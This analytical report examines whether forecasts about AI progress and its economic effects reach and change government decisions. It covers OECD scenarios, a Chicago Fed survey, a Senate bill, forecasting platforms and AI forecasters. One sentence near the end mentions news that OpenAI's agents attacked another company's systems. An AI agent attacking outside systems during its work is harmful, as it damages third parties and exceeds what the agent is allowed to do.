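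### From a plateau to rapid acceleration

Bengio and colleagues reach that range by considering what could change the measured trends. They conclude that exponential growth in the inputs to AI (computing power, data and better algorithms) is technically feasible until around 2030, but give several reasons why progress might slow anyway. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing power alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so investors might stop paying if revenue disappoints. Good training data could run short. Recent gains in reasoning may also not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress could instead accelerate if AI speeds up its own development.

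The OECD turned these considerations into four scenarios for 2030, each with a historical parallel:

- Progress stalls, and AI can do some tasks that take people hours but needs a lot of help. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster in a similar way after about 1960.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant. Antibiotic discovery slowed like this once scientists had found the easy ones.
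- Progress continues, and AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month. The parallel is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at an accelerating rate from 2000 to 2020.

The parallels make each scenario easier to believe, but they don't show how often technologies follow each path. A forecaster would want a base rate, which requires counting how many fast-improving technologies stalled and how many sped up. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. Like the British government's scenarios, the four have no probabilities attached.

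Forecasts would have been easy to get, because the Forecasting Research Institute was already working with the writers and had a panel of several hundred people. LEAP had asked about three scenarios of its own, but the institute had misreported the result and was still correcting it when the period for evidence closed in late 2025. The section on capabilities does not use that result.

The OECD's lowest scenario is also already out of date. It assumes that progress stops soon after 2025, but the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time grew roughly sixfold between late 2025 and May 2026. Progress could still stall before 2030, but AI systems would already be much more capable than the OECD describes.

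### A working paper from the Chicago Fed

People did give probabilities for AI scenarios in a study that came out a month later. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups how AI would change the US economy:

- academic economists, including people who publish on AI and faculty from the top 100 departments
- staff of the companies that build the most advanced models
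- researchers on AI policy at American think tanks
- superforecasters
- members of the public

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study as a working paper in March 2026. Its joint first authors are Ezra Karger, who works at the bank, and Otto Kuusela, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute. Philip Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg are co-authors, and Open Philanthropy funded the research. According to the cover, the bank does not edit its working papers and the opinions are the authors' own. The study therefore does not represent the Federal Reserve's view, and it is more like LEAP than a central bank's economic forecast.

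Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 that closely resemble LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. A capability counts only if AI achieves it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Unlike the LEAP survey that caused the problem, this one asked respondents for their own probability of each scenario. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance and moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance.

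Respondents then forecast the economy both without assuming any scenario and under each one. Without assuming a scenario, the median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. An economy that grew by 2.5% a year for 25 years would end up about 22% larger than one that grew by 1.7%.

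If progress is rapid, economists expected growth of 3.5%, and experts as a whole expected about 4%. Economists also expected that by 2050 the richest tenth of households would hold 80% of wealth and the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The rest would happen anyway, largely because the population is ageing.

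These would be large changes, but they have precedents. American growth was similarly fast after the Second World War, and participation was similarly low before women entered the workforce in large numbers. The forecasts are much less dramatic than those of some AI company leaders and of economists who think AI could produce explosive growth, but far above the lowest estimates from economic models. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, for example, adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

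The most useful finding for officials may be why experts disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two economists both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Anna gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens, so her overall forecast is 3%. Ben gives it a 20% chance and expects 3% growth, so his is 2.2%. If Ben accepted Anna's probability, his forecast would rise only to 2.25%. If he instead accepted her growth estimate for rapid progress, it would rise to 2.8%.

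Karger and colleagues found that real experts disagree in much the same way. Most of their disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. The 2022 tournament had produced a similar result on extinction. More accurate forecasts of test scores would therefore do little to settle the argument about growth and jobs. A finance ministry would learn more from evidence about how firms change once they have very capable systems.

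Survey respondents also estimated how much each of six policy proposals would change growth and participation, both overall and if progress is rapid. Asking for a policy's effect avoids confusing that effect with the danger that prompted the policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported both retraining and the broader measures.

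The main weakness is that the forecasts will take years to check. The earliest are for 2030, and even then one year's growth will be weak evidence of which forecast was more accurate, because recessions and recoveries routinely move growth by more than the half a percentage point between the panel's forecast and the usual one. Rosenberg argues for recording what each group believes now so that governments can see later whose judgement to trust. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it won't help governments write budgets before 2030.

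Publication in the bank's series does not put the paper on the scale of uptake, since the bank neither paid for the forecasts nor adopted them. The acknowledgements are better evidence. Karger and colleagues thank seminar attendees at the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress its budget and economic projections, for their feedback on the project. This shows that a named study reached officials, the second level of the scale, and supports Rosenberg's statement that the institute has presented its work there. If the forecasts had persuaded the office, any change would appear in its projections of growth or participation, but no such change is known to have come from them.

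### A Senate bill that calls for forecasts

The seminar seems to be the closest that judgement-based AI forecasts have come to Congress. No superforecaster or organiser of an AI forecasting panel appears to have testified there about such forecasts. Some senators, however, want the Department of Labor to produce regular forecasts.

On 3 December 2025, senators from both parties introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. According to Senator Hickenlooper's office, the bill directs the department to work with other agencies, including the Census Bureau, on a framework for measuring and forecasting AI's effects on workers. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, the department would have to publish a list of at least 15 AI-sensitive occupations within 240 days. At least once a year, it would forecast each one two, four and eight years ahead, and it would keep a public archive. The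 bill would authorise $18 million for 2026 to 2030.

The forecasts would be prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true figure with a stated probability. Suppose the department says there is an 80% chance that an occupation with 100,000 workers will have between 80,000 and 105,000 in four years, and the figure turns out to be 78,000. A standard scoring rule for such intervals, in which lower scores are better, adds the width of the range, 25,000, to ten times the miss of 2,000, for a score of 45,000. A vague range of 60,000 to 120,000 would have scored 60,000, and an overconfident one of 95,000 to 100,000 would have scored 175,000. The rule rewards ranges that are as narrow as the evidence allows.

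With 15 occupations and three horizons, the department would publish at least 45 such ranges a year. If each had an 80% chance of containing the true figure, about 36 of 45 should do so. This would be a weaker test than 45 independent forecasts, because a single advance in AI could affect most of the occupations at once. It would still give the public a scored government record on AI and jobs, with the first results after two years.

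Forecasters also need data to resolve their questions. Digital Policy Alert's *AI workforce projections, research, and evaluations to promote AI readiness and employment* reports that the bill would expand federal data on AI adoption and AI-related redundancies. This would also help outside panels such as LEAP, whose forecast of working hours was hard to interpret partly because researchers kept revising the starting figure.

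None of this requires superforecasters or an expert panel, but the bill's text refers to "best practices in forecasting" AI's impact on the workforce and to low-cost ways of producing benchmark forecasts. Such a benchmark would be useful because the participants in the 2022 tournament did not clearly beat a simple extension of the trend. If the department published one beside its own forecasts, anyone could check whether its extra work had improved them.

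Summaries of the bill differ on what its prize competition would reward. BillTrack50 describes a prize for accurate forecasts of AI's effect on the labour market, which would resemble a small version of IARPA's tournament, while PolicyRisk describes one for tests of how well AI can automate work, which would not involve forecasting.

Senators also discussed the bill at a hearing. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*, Hickenlooper said that "informed policy starts with good data" and that the bill would improve forecasts of workforce needs. Witnesses largely supported the bill's emphasis on collecting more labour market data.

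Congress has not passed the bill, so it has not yet requested these forecasts, and the case falls short of even the first level of uptake. If the bill passed, the law would commission the forecasts, and officials would receive them automatically because a department would write them. According to BillTrack50, the department would also have to report on how it would use the new data and tools to choose training programmes and measure their performance. Nearly every other case lacks such a written official account of how forecasts were supposed to affect decisions. By July 2026, the bill had not moved beyond the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* listed no amendments.

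## Do the forecasts reach decision-makers, and do they change decisions?

Governments have kept few public records of what they did with these forecasts, so the levels of uptake below are based on contracts, dated briefings, official publications and, where nothing better exists, the forecasters' own accounts.

| Case | Government link | What officials received | Highest level shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
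| IARPA tournament and analysts' market | US intelligence paid for both | Market prices on a classified network | Citation, in 10 to 20 reports |
| Foretell, INFER and RAND's platform | Officials asked for forecasts, according to the operators | Quarterly reports, alerts and a seminar talk | Delivery |
| Cosmic Bazaar | British intelligence staff ran it | Forecasts on an internal website | Delivery |
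| Government Office for Science scenarios | The office wrote them for departments | Reports without probabilities | Citation |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | None | Public report | None |
| LEAP and METR's pilot study, in the International AI Safety Report | About 30 governments back the report | A few figures in the text | Citation |
| Metaculus's dates for general AI | None | Public web page | Possibly citation, in 2023 |
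| Metaculus's Covid-19 tournament | Virginia's health department asked for it | Forecasts for planning | Delivery |
| AI Pathways | Organisers had US policymakers in mind | Public report | None |
| Study of AI and epidemics | Forecasters advised officials, by their own account | Confidential advice | Delivery, perhaps citation |
| Workshop on a US government AI project | None | Public report | None |
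| Swift Centre competition | Entrants addressed ministers | No known recipient | None |
| Chicago Fed working paper | A central bank published it | Seminar at the Congressional Budget Office | Delivery |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Bill before the Senate | Nothing yet | None |

No case reaches the fourth level, in which an official credits a forecast with affecting a decision. Public bodies ran or requested the analysts' market, Cosmic Bazaar, the British scenarios and Virginia's tournament, and officials received the results of all four. But these cases offer almost no public numerical forecasts about AI. Virginia's questions were about Covid-19, the market dealt mainly with geopolitics, Cosmic Bazaar's answers on AI are unpublished, and the scenarios include no probabilities. Most numerical forecasts about AI come from charity-funded researchers, and officials see them only if someone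 brings them. No AI forecast appears to have passed the first three levels in turn, in which a government requests it, officials receive it and an official document cites it.

### The path from an issue to a decision

The Swift Centre describes eight stages in how a central government handles an issue. Someone identifies it. Researchers, companies and campaigners give it "oxygen" through reports and events. Policy officials start monitoring it, then escalate it by writing to senior leaders, who tell them to ignore it, keep watching it or bring options. Officials then set out the options and recommend one. The leader decides, and officials implement the decision.

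The study of AI and epidemics could stall at several of these points. Its researchers identified an issue and drew attention to it by publishing. An official who read the study might start monitoring AI systems' scores on the virology test, because the experts expected a much higher risk of a major epidemic once AI matched a top team. To escalate the issue, she would have to tell a senior leader what this meant for her own country, which the forecast does not cover. If the leader asked for options, the forecasts about safeguards would be the most useful part of the study, although they do not separate the two measures.

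Other forecasts stop at earlier stages. Dates for AGI and probabilities of extinction attract press coverage, which is the oxygen stage, but they don't show a department what to do next. Platform questions about the next year or two suit monitoring, and Cosmic Bazaar's question about Mozambique came close to escalation when it led other officials to look again at the risk. The British scenarios have reached the advice stage, since the Department of Health and Social Care tested strategies against them. Forecasts of what a policy would achieve also belong in advice, but the AI Pathways forecasts were published in a report, and there is no sign that they got beyond the oxygen stage.

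The Swift Centre would rather skip the early stages and give leaders a finished policy paper or a drafted law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an issue has a 70% chance of surviving each of the six handovers between identification and decision. It then has a 12% chance of reaching a decision, while a paper that enters at the advice stage has only one handover left and so a 70% chance. This comparison overstates the shortcut's advantage, because the leader has asked for the officials' options but not for the outsider's paper.

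Advice to ministers can also leave out a forecast's probability. In the essay *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the Swift Centre's executive director, a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, expects a minister's private office or a senior official to send back any submission containing a raw percentage as too technical. The director also recalls ministers who could not read a graph properly. This is one insider's account, and the centre sells help with the problem.

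### Why so few forecasts get through

Researchers have chosen most of the questions. In an interview with Samotin and colleagues, one official complained that supporters of forecasting concentrated on "asking things that can be measured", which made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Asking officials for their questions may not solve this, because the Swift Centre's director says senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at.

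Another of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That is often true, but it depends on the choice. The £100 million safeguard discussed earlier is worth buying only if the chance of a £2 billion loss is above 5%, so moving from 20% to 40% changes nothing. But an official who thinks the chance is 4% would not buy it. If she expects a panel to tell her either 2% (three chances in four) or 10% (one chance in four), the forecast is worth £25 million to her before she sees it, because there is a one-in-four chance that it will lead her to buy the safeguard and gain £100 million on average. If the panel could only say 3% or 4.5%, its forecast would be worth nothing to her, however accurate it was, because both are below 5%. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, similarly argued that agencies need a way to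 convert predicted outcomes into measures of value.

Long-range forecasts are harder to use in decisions. One interviewee called the analysts' market "interesting, but not immediately relevant", even though most of its questions were about the near future. A forecast for 2050 is even less relevant to this year's budget.

Officials may also disagree with the panels about timing. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 US national security practitioners, including former under secretaries, retired generals and serving officials. Most expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The median forecast among LEAP's experts, surveyed the same spring, was 2050 if AGI arrives this century. LEAP's definition of AGI is different and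 very demanding, but its date still either had not reached most of the practitioners or had not persuaded them.

Another obstacle is that the market did not systematically explain its probabilities. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that readers of intelligence struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. Others wanted a box explaining the method, how many forecasters took part, who they were, and how accurate they had been. Yet few interviewees blamed a lack of transparency for the market's failure. The researchers suggest that people might have had more to say about the method if they had used the forecasts more.

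Experiments suggest that numerical probabilities affect officials who read them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals that tested the old worry that precise probabilities mislead decision-makers. Participants who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. This is an argument for giving officials a tested panel's numerical forecast instead of asking them to produce their own.

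Many officials do not want to be scored. An interviewee thought mid-level bureaucrats would be "very apprehensive" about a record of their errors. The market also gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight, and one analyst had assumed its users were bored people without a real job. But 1,894 national security officials volunteered for a study of their judgements in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), and two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Officials will apparently accept being measured in a study, but they may object more when the scores could affect their careers.

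Somebody also has to be responsible for the system. As one interviewee said, "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Samotin and colleagues found wide agreement that forecasting needed a senior champion, preferably one who controlled money. One interviewee thought that putting a few crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief would make other offices want them too.

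Funding for this forecasting has mostly come from outside government, and it has become less secure. Coefficient Giving funded INFER and LEAP under its former name, Open Philanthropy. It is now winding down its Forecasting Fund and expects to support fewer projects than it had announced, according to a notice dated 25 February 2026 in its *Request for Proposals*.

In an essay, the director of Britain's Swift Centre writes that the Bank of England and the team that trains the civil service's 50,000 policy officials were once interested in the centre's forecasting workshops. No funder would pay for the workshops or for the six months needed to get through procurement. The director also writes that Britain has closed its "internal forecasting market". This is probably Cosmic Bazaar, but the director doesn't name the platform or say when it closed.

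Secrecy may hide some official use of forecasts. Analysts cited the American prediction market in classified reports, and outsiders know this only because researchers interviewed insiders. The absence of public citations is therefore weak evidence that officials ignore AI forecasts. But the interviews also found little use of the market, so it would be unwise to assume that officials rely heavily on AI forecasts in private.

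### Has forecasting had long enough?

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no proof forecasting has led to better decisions. Marcus, who wrote the essay and was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that donors linked to effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He compares its supporters to blockchain enthusiasts who have a tool and look for a problem to use it on. Supporters of other causes can point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria, but he sees no comparable results from forecasting. He considers speculative grants reasonable only if funders stop when the large successes fail to appear.

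Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute, who has an interest in the answer, replied that much of the influence is confidential and that efforts to make forecasts directly useful to decision-makers began only in the last few years. He thinks forecasting groups should be compared with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose influence is also hard to measure. A member of the Swift Centre's staff corrected Marcus's claim that the centre had received millions in funding, but agreed that donors had spent too much on platforms and research. The staff member also said that the centre was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy and was about to second someone to an influential decision-making committee. These two claims cannot be checked because the staff member did not name the minister or the committee.

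A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has made forecasting grants, agreed with Marcus that enthusiasm for forecasting had outrun the evidence but thought it too early to judge. This person knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, so further gains in precision were probably not worth paying for. They saw a better reason to fund forecasting in the process, which makes people write clear questions, discuss disagreements openly and record their reasoning. If that is right, forecasting could improve a decision even when the final number is never shared, though this benefit would be harder to prove.

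The best-documented effect of forecasts on a decision involves a funder, not a government. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. Rosenberg says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that the funder's public write-up cites the tournament. Coefficient Giving also funds the institute that ran the tournament, so it was unusually likely to read the results. Still, no government case has both a named decision and a document that cites the forecasts.

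Marcus is right about the public record, and 15 years after IARPA's tournament began, supporters can no longer excuse it by saying the idea is new. But his argument does not show that accurate forecasts are useless, because most of the money was spent on making forecasts and little on getting anyone to use them. The founder of Cultivate Labs, the company that wrote Cosmic Bazaar's software, says his businesses have worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. By his account, those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders did not use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He is defending his own product, but his experience matches the American interviews. In an earlier forum discussion, *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, a commenter also found the public impact of Metaculus and INFER underwhelming for the money,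 while allowing for some private influence.

### What reformers propose

The most complete plan for getting forecasts to decision-makers is *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the incoming US administration that the Federation of American Scientists published in December 2024. Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024) admit that IARPA chose questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to hire a government-funded research centre for a new pilot programme, with officials from bodies such as the National Security Council helping to write the questions. The forecasts would go into regular intelligence briefings, senior leaders would receive training, and policymakers would have a simple way to request more forecasts.

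The plan addresses the choice of questions, the missing reasons and the lack of an owner. Its most valuable part is probably the proposed review of how forecasts influenced decisions, which could produce the evidence that every case so far lacks. The plan needs a senior sponsor before it can start, and nobody appears to have volunteered. RAND's platform, one of the two possible hosts that the memo names, has since closed. Hickman works for Metaculus, whose prototype dashboard illustrates the memo, and so has an interest in the proposal.

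The Federation of American Scientists memo opens with a remark by RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that when wars cost trillions of dollars, one percentage point of extra accuracy could be worth tens of billions. One per cent of a $2 trillion war is $20 billion. But better accuracy saves money only if it changes what leaders do, and whether it does is in doubt.

Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, and 60% said yes. One thought the requirement would stop people from cherry-picking evidence as a report moved up the chain. Opponents expected analysts to comply only as a formality, or to resent the tool. Requiring analysts to explain disagreements still seems worth trying, because each explanation would be a written record of how the analyst had used the forecast.

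In their 2026 RAND paper, Stebbins and colleagues present forecasting as an addition to techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which people argue from an opponent's point of view. This should make forecasts less threatening to experts who have built careers on their judgement. But the paper is for analysts and their managers, and better-trained analysts will not help much if the people they brief do not want probabilities.

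In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman of RAND and Metaculus also set out a procedure that ends with a briefing. They first agree the topic, timetable and stakeholders. They then write scenarios, break them down into drivers and early signals, and turn the signals into questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most informative, feed the forecasts back into the scenarios and brief policymakers in time for the planning cycle. Foretell had already linked scenarios to forecasts in 2020. The newer procedure improves on it by filtering for useful questions and by attending to timing, since officials can do little with a good forecast that arrives after the budget closes.

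At the 2026 conference hosted by Harvard Kennedy School, Ezra Karger said researchers often start with the academic literature when they should start with the questions policymakers care about. Former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem offered a way to find such questions in emergency planning. She judges success by the harm officials avoid, so a disaster that kills 4,000 people instead of 100,000 is a partial success. A forecaster could then estimate how many deaths each measure would prevent, which bears much more directly on an official's choice than the probability of the disaster.

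A single office may be the most realistic place to start using forecasts. The CNAS report includes a case study of the State Department bureau responsible for narcotics and law enforcement, which used forecasting tournaments. A bureau has a narrow set of problems and a head who can decide to use the results, which removes two of the difficulties that caused the intelligence agencies' market to fail.

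### AI systems as forecasters

Good forecasts may soon cost very little. The leading AI systems now perform roughly as well as the best human forecasters on the two main public tests that compare them, ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments. In Metaculus's tournament of early 2026, the ten Pro forecasters and the leading automated forecasters, or bots, answered the same 99 questions about events up to May.

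Metaculus combined each side's forecasts and compared the two teams. The Pros won by 1.25 points, but the 95% interval ran from a Pro win by 4.87 points to a bot win by 2.37, so chance could explain the difference. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros had won by 20.03 points. If these points follow Metaculus's usual logarithmic rule, then where the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the Pros typically gave it about 61% in 2025 and 50.6% in 2026.

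Individual Pros kept a clearer lead, with nine of the ten outscoring every bot. The Pro team also did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Teams of two to ten bots did better than the best single bot, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. A department would therefore get a better answer by averaging forecasts from a few good AI systems than by averaging every AI forecast it could find.

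Good Judgment has many objections to ForecastBench. In early 2026 it noted that superforecasters still led on questions taken from prediction markets, with an error of 0.40 against 0.59 for the best AI system. It called them "almost 50% more accurate", though these figures mean that their error was about a third smaller. It added that the benchmark does not test teamwork, updating or writing good questions. It also objected that the human forecasts date from 2024. That objection does not apply to Metaculus's test, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same months and the teams still finished close together.

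The company's objection about the type of question is harder to answer. Warren Hatch, its chief executive, says machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. Metaculus's questions were typically about topics such as Tesla's deliveries in one quarter. Neither test shows how well AI would forecast the effect of a licensing law, but human panels have no good record on such questions either.

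Rosenberg expects AI to make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. At that rate, a $20,000 consultation with human forecasters would cost under $200. An official could ask her own question, reword it an hour later, and get written reasons each time. She could also give the system confidential documents, which decision-makers have told the institute is especially important. The system would also answer hundreds of tedious conditional questions. Cheap forecasts would therefore reduce several obstacles, including researchers' control over questions, the lack of reasons, and the dependence on charities.

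AI forecasting tools would not make officials want forecasts. Metaculus and INFER let anyone read their forecasts for free, so price never kept officials away. People who had built AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, told the Swift Centre's director that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. An AI system could suggest questions too, but somebody in the department would still have to decide which ones mattered. It also could not make a question about 2040 resolve sooner, though its record on thousands of short-term questions would be easy to check.

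People would remain responsible, as Kayyem wants. A minister cannot defend a failed policy by saying that software had forecast an 80% chance of success. In AI policy, a department that asked a company's model to forecast the effects of regulating that company would also need some assurance that the forecast was impartial.

Tetlock said it was "strange" to spend so much time improving human probability judgement when AI may soon match or pass the best human forecasters. Karger, who runs ForecastBench, concludes that the field should concentrate on being useful. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, suggests that AI systems may use forecasts in their own work even if people do not. A civil servant who asks an AI assistant to draft a briefing might then rely on a forecast without knowing it, which would make the forecast's influence even harder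 to trace.

### How to test whether a forecast changes a decision

A fair test of whether forecasts change decisions would ask each official for a probability and a choice between policy options, both before and after reading a briefing. A randomly chosen half would get a briefing that included the panel's forecast, and the rest would get the same briefing without it. Say the panel's forecast is 40%. If officials who see it move from 10% to 25%, and the others move from 10% to 16%, the forecast accounts for nine points of the first group's 15-point increase.

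In a test of whether forecasts change decisions, the policy that officials choose matters more than the probability they give, because they can change their estimate and keep their plan. If 10% of people switched options without the forecast and 25% with it, two groups of about 55 would produce a difference of roughly twice its standard error, which is barely convincing. The 111 respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey would therefore be just about enough if the effect were that large. Their answers could also serve as a baseline, although the survey closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the survey's launch that her institute had found such people very difficult to reach.

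*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a similar design outside government, in an online game where participants play city managers. They make a forecast, have a chance to see advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human expert, and then forecast again. One part of the experiment shows the advice automatically, to measure how far people rely on it. Another requires participants to enter a code within a time limit to see the advice, to measure whether they seek it out. A test with officials should measure the two separately, because a forecast that nobody opens needs a different remedy from one that people read and reject.

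The participants in that game only played the role of officials. Friedman and colleagues studied national security professionals, but they tested whether numbers affect choices, not whether a panel's forecast about AI affects them. In the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Vivalt wrote that she knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, and that she was working on one. She also expects that the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasts will do nothing substantive with them. No published experiment appears to have shown officials a forecast about AI and measured what they did next.

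Even a good experiment would not test real decisions, because officials may behave differently when money and careers are at stake. The founder of Cultivate Labs suggests that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. For example, a department considering the £100 million safeguard could record that it puts the chance of the loss at 4%, does not plan to buy, and would buy if the chance were above 5%. If the panel then forecast 10% and the department bought the safeguard, the record would show that the forecast changed the decision. The department would need to keep such a record for every decision on which it consulted the panel, including those the forecast did not change, because otherwise it could publish only the successes.
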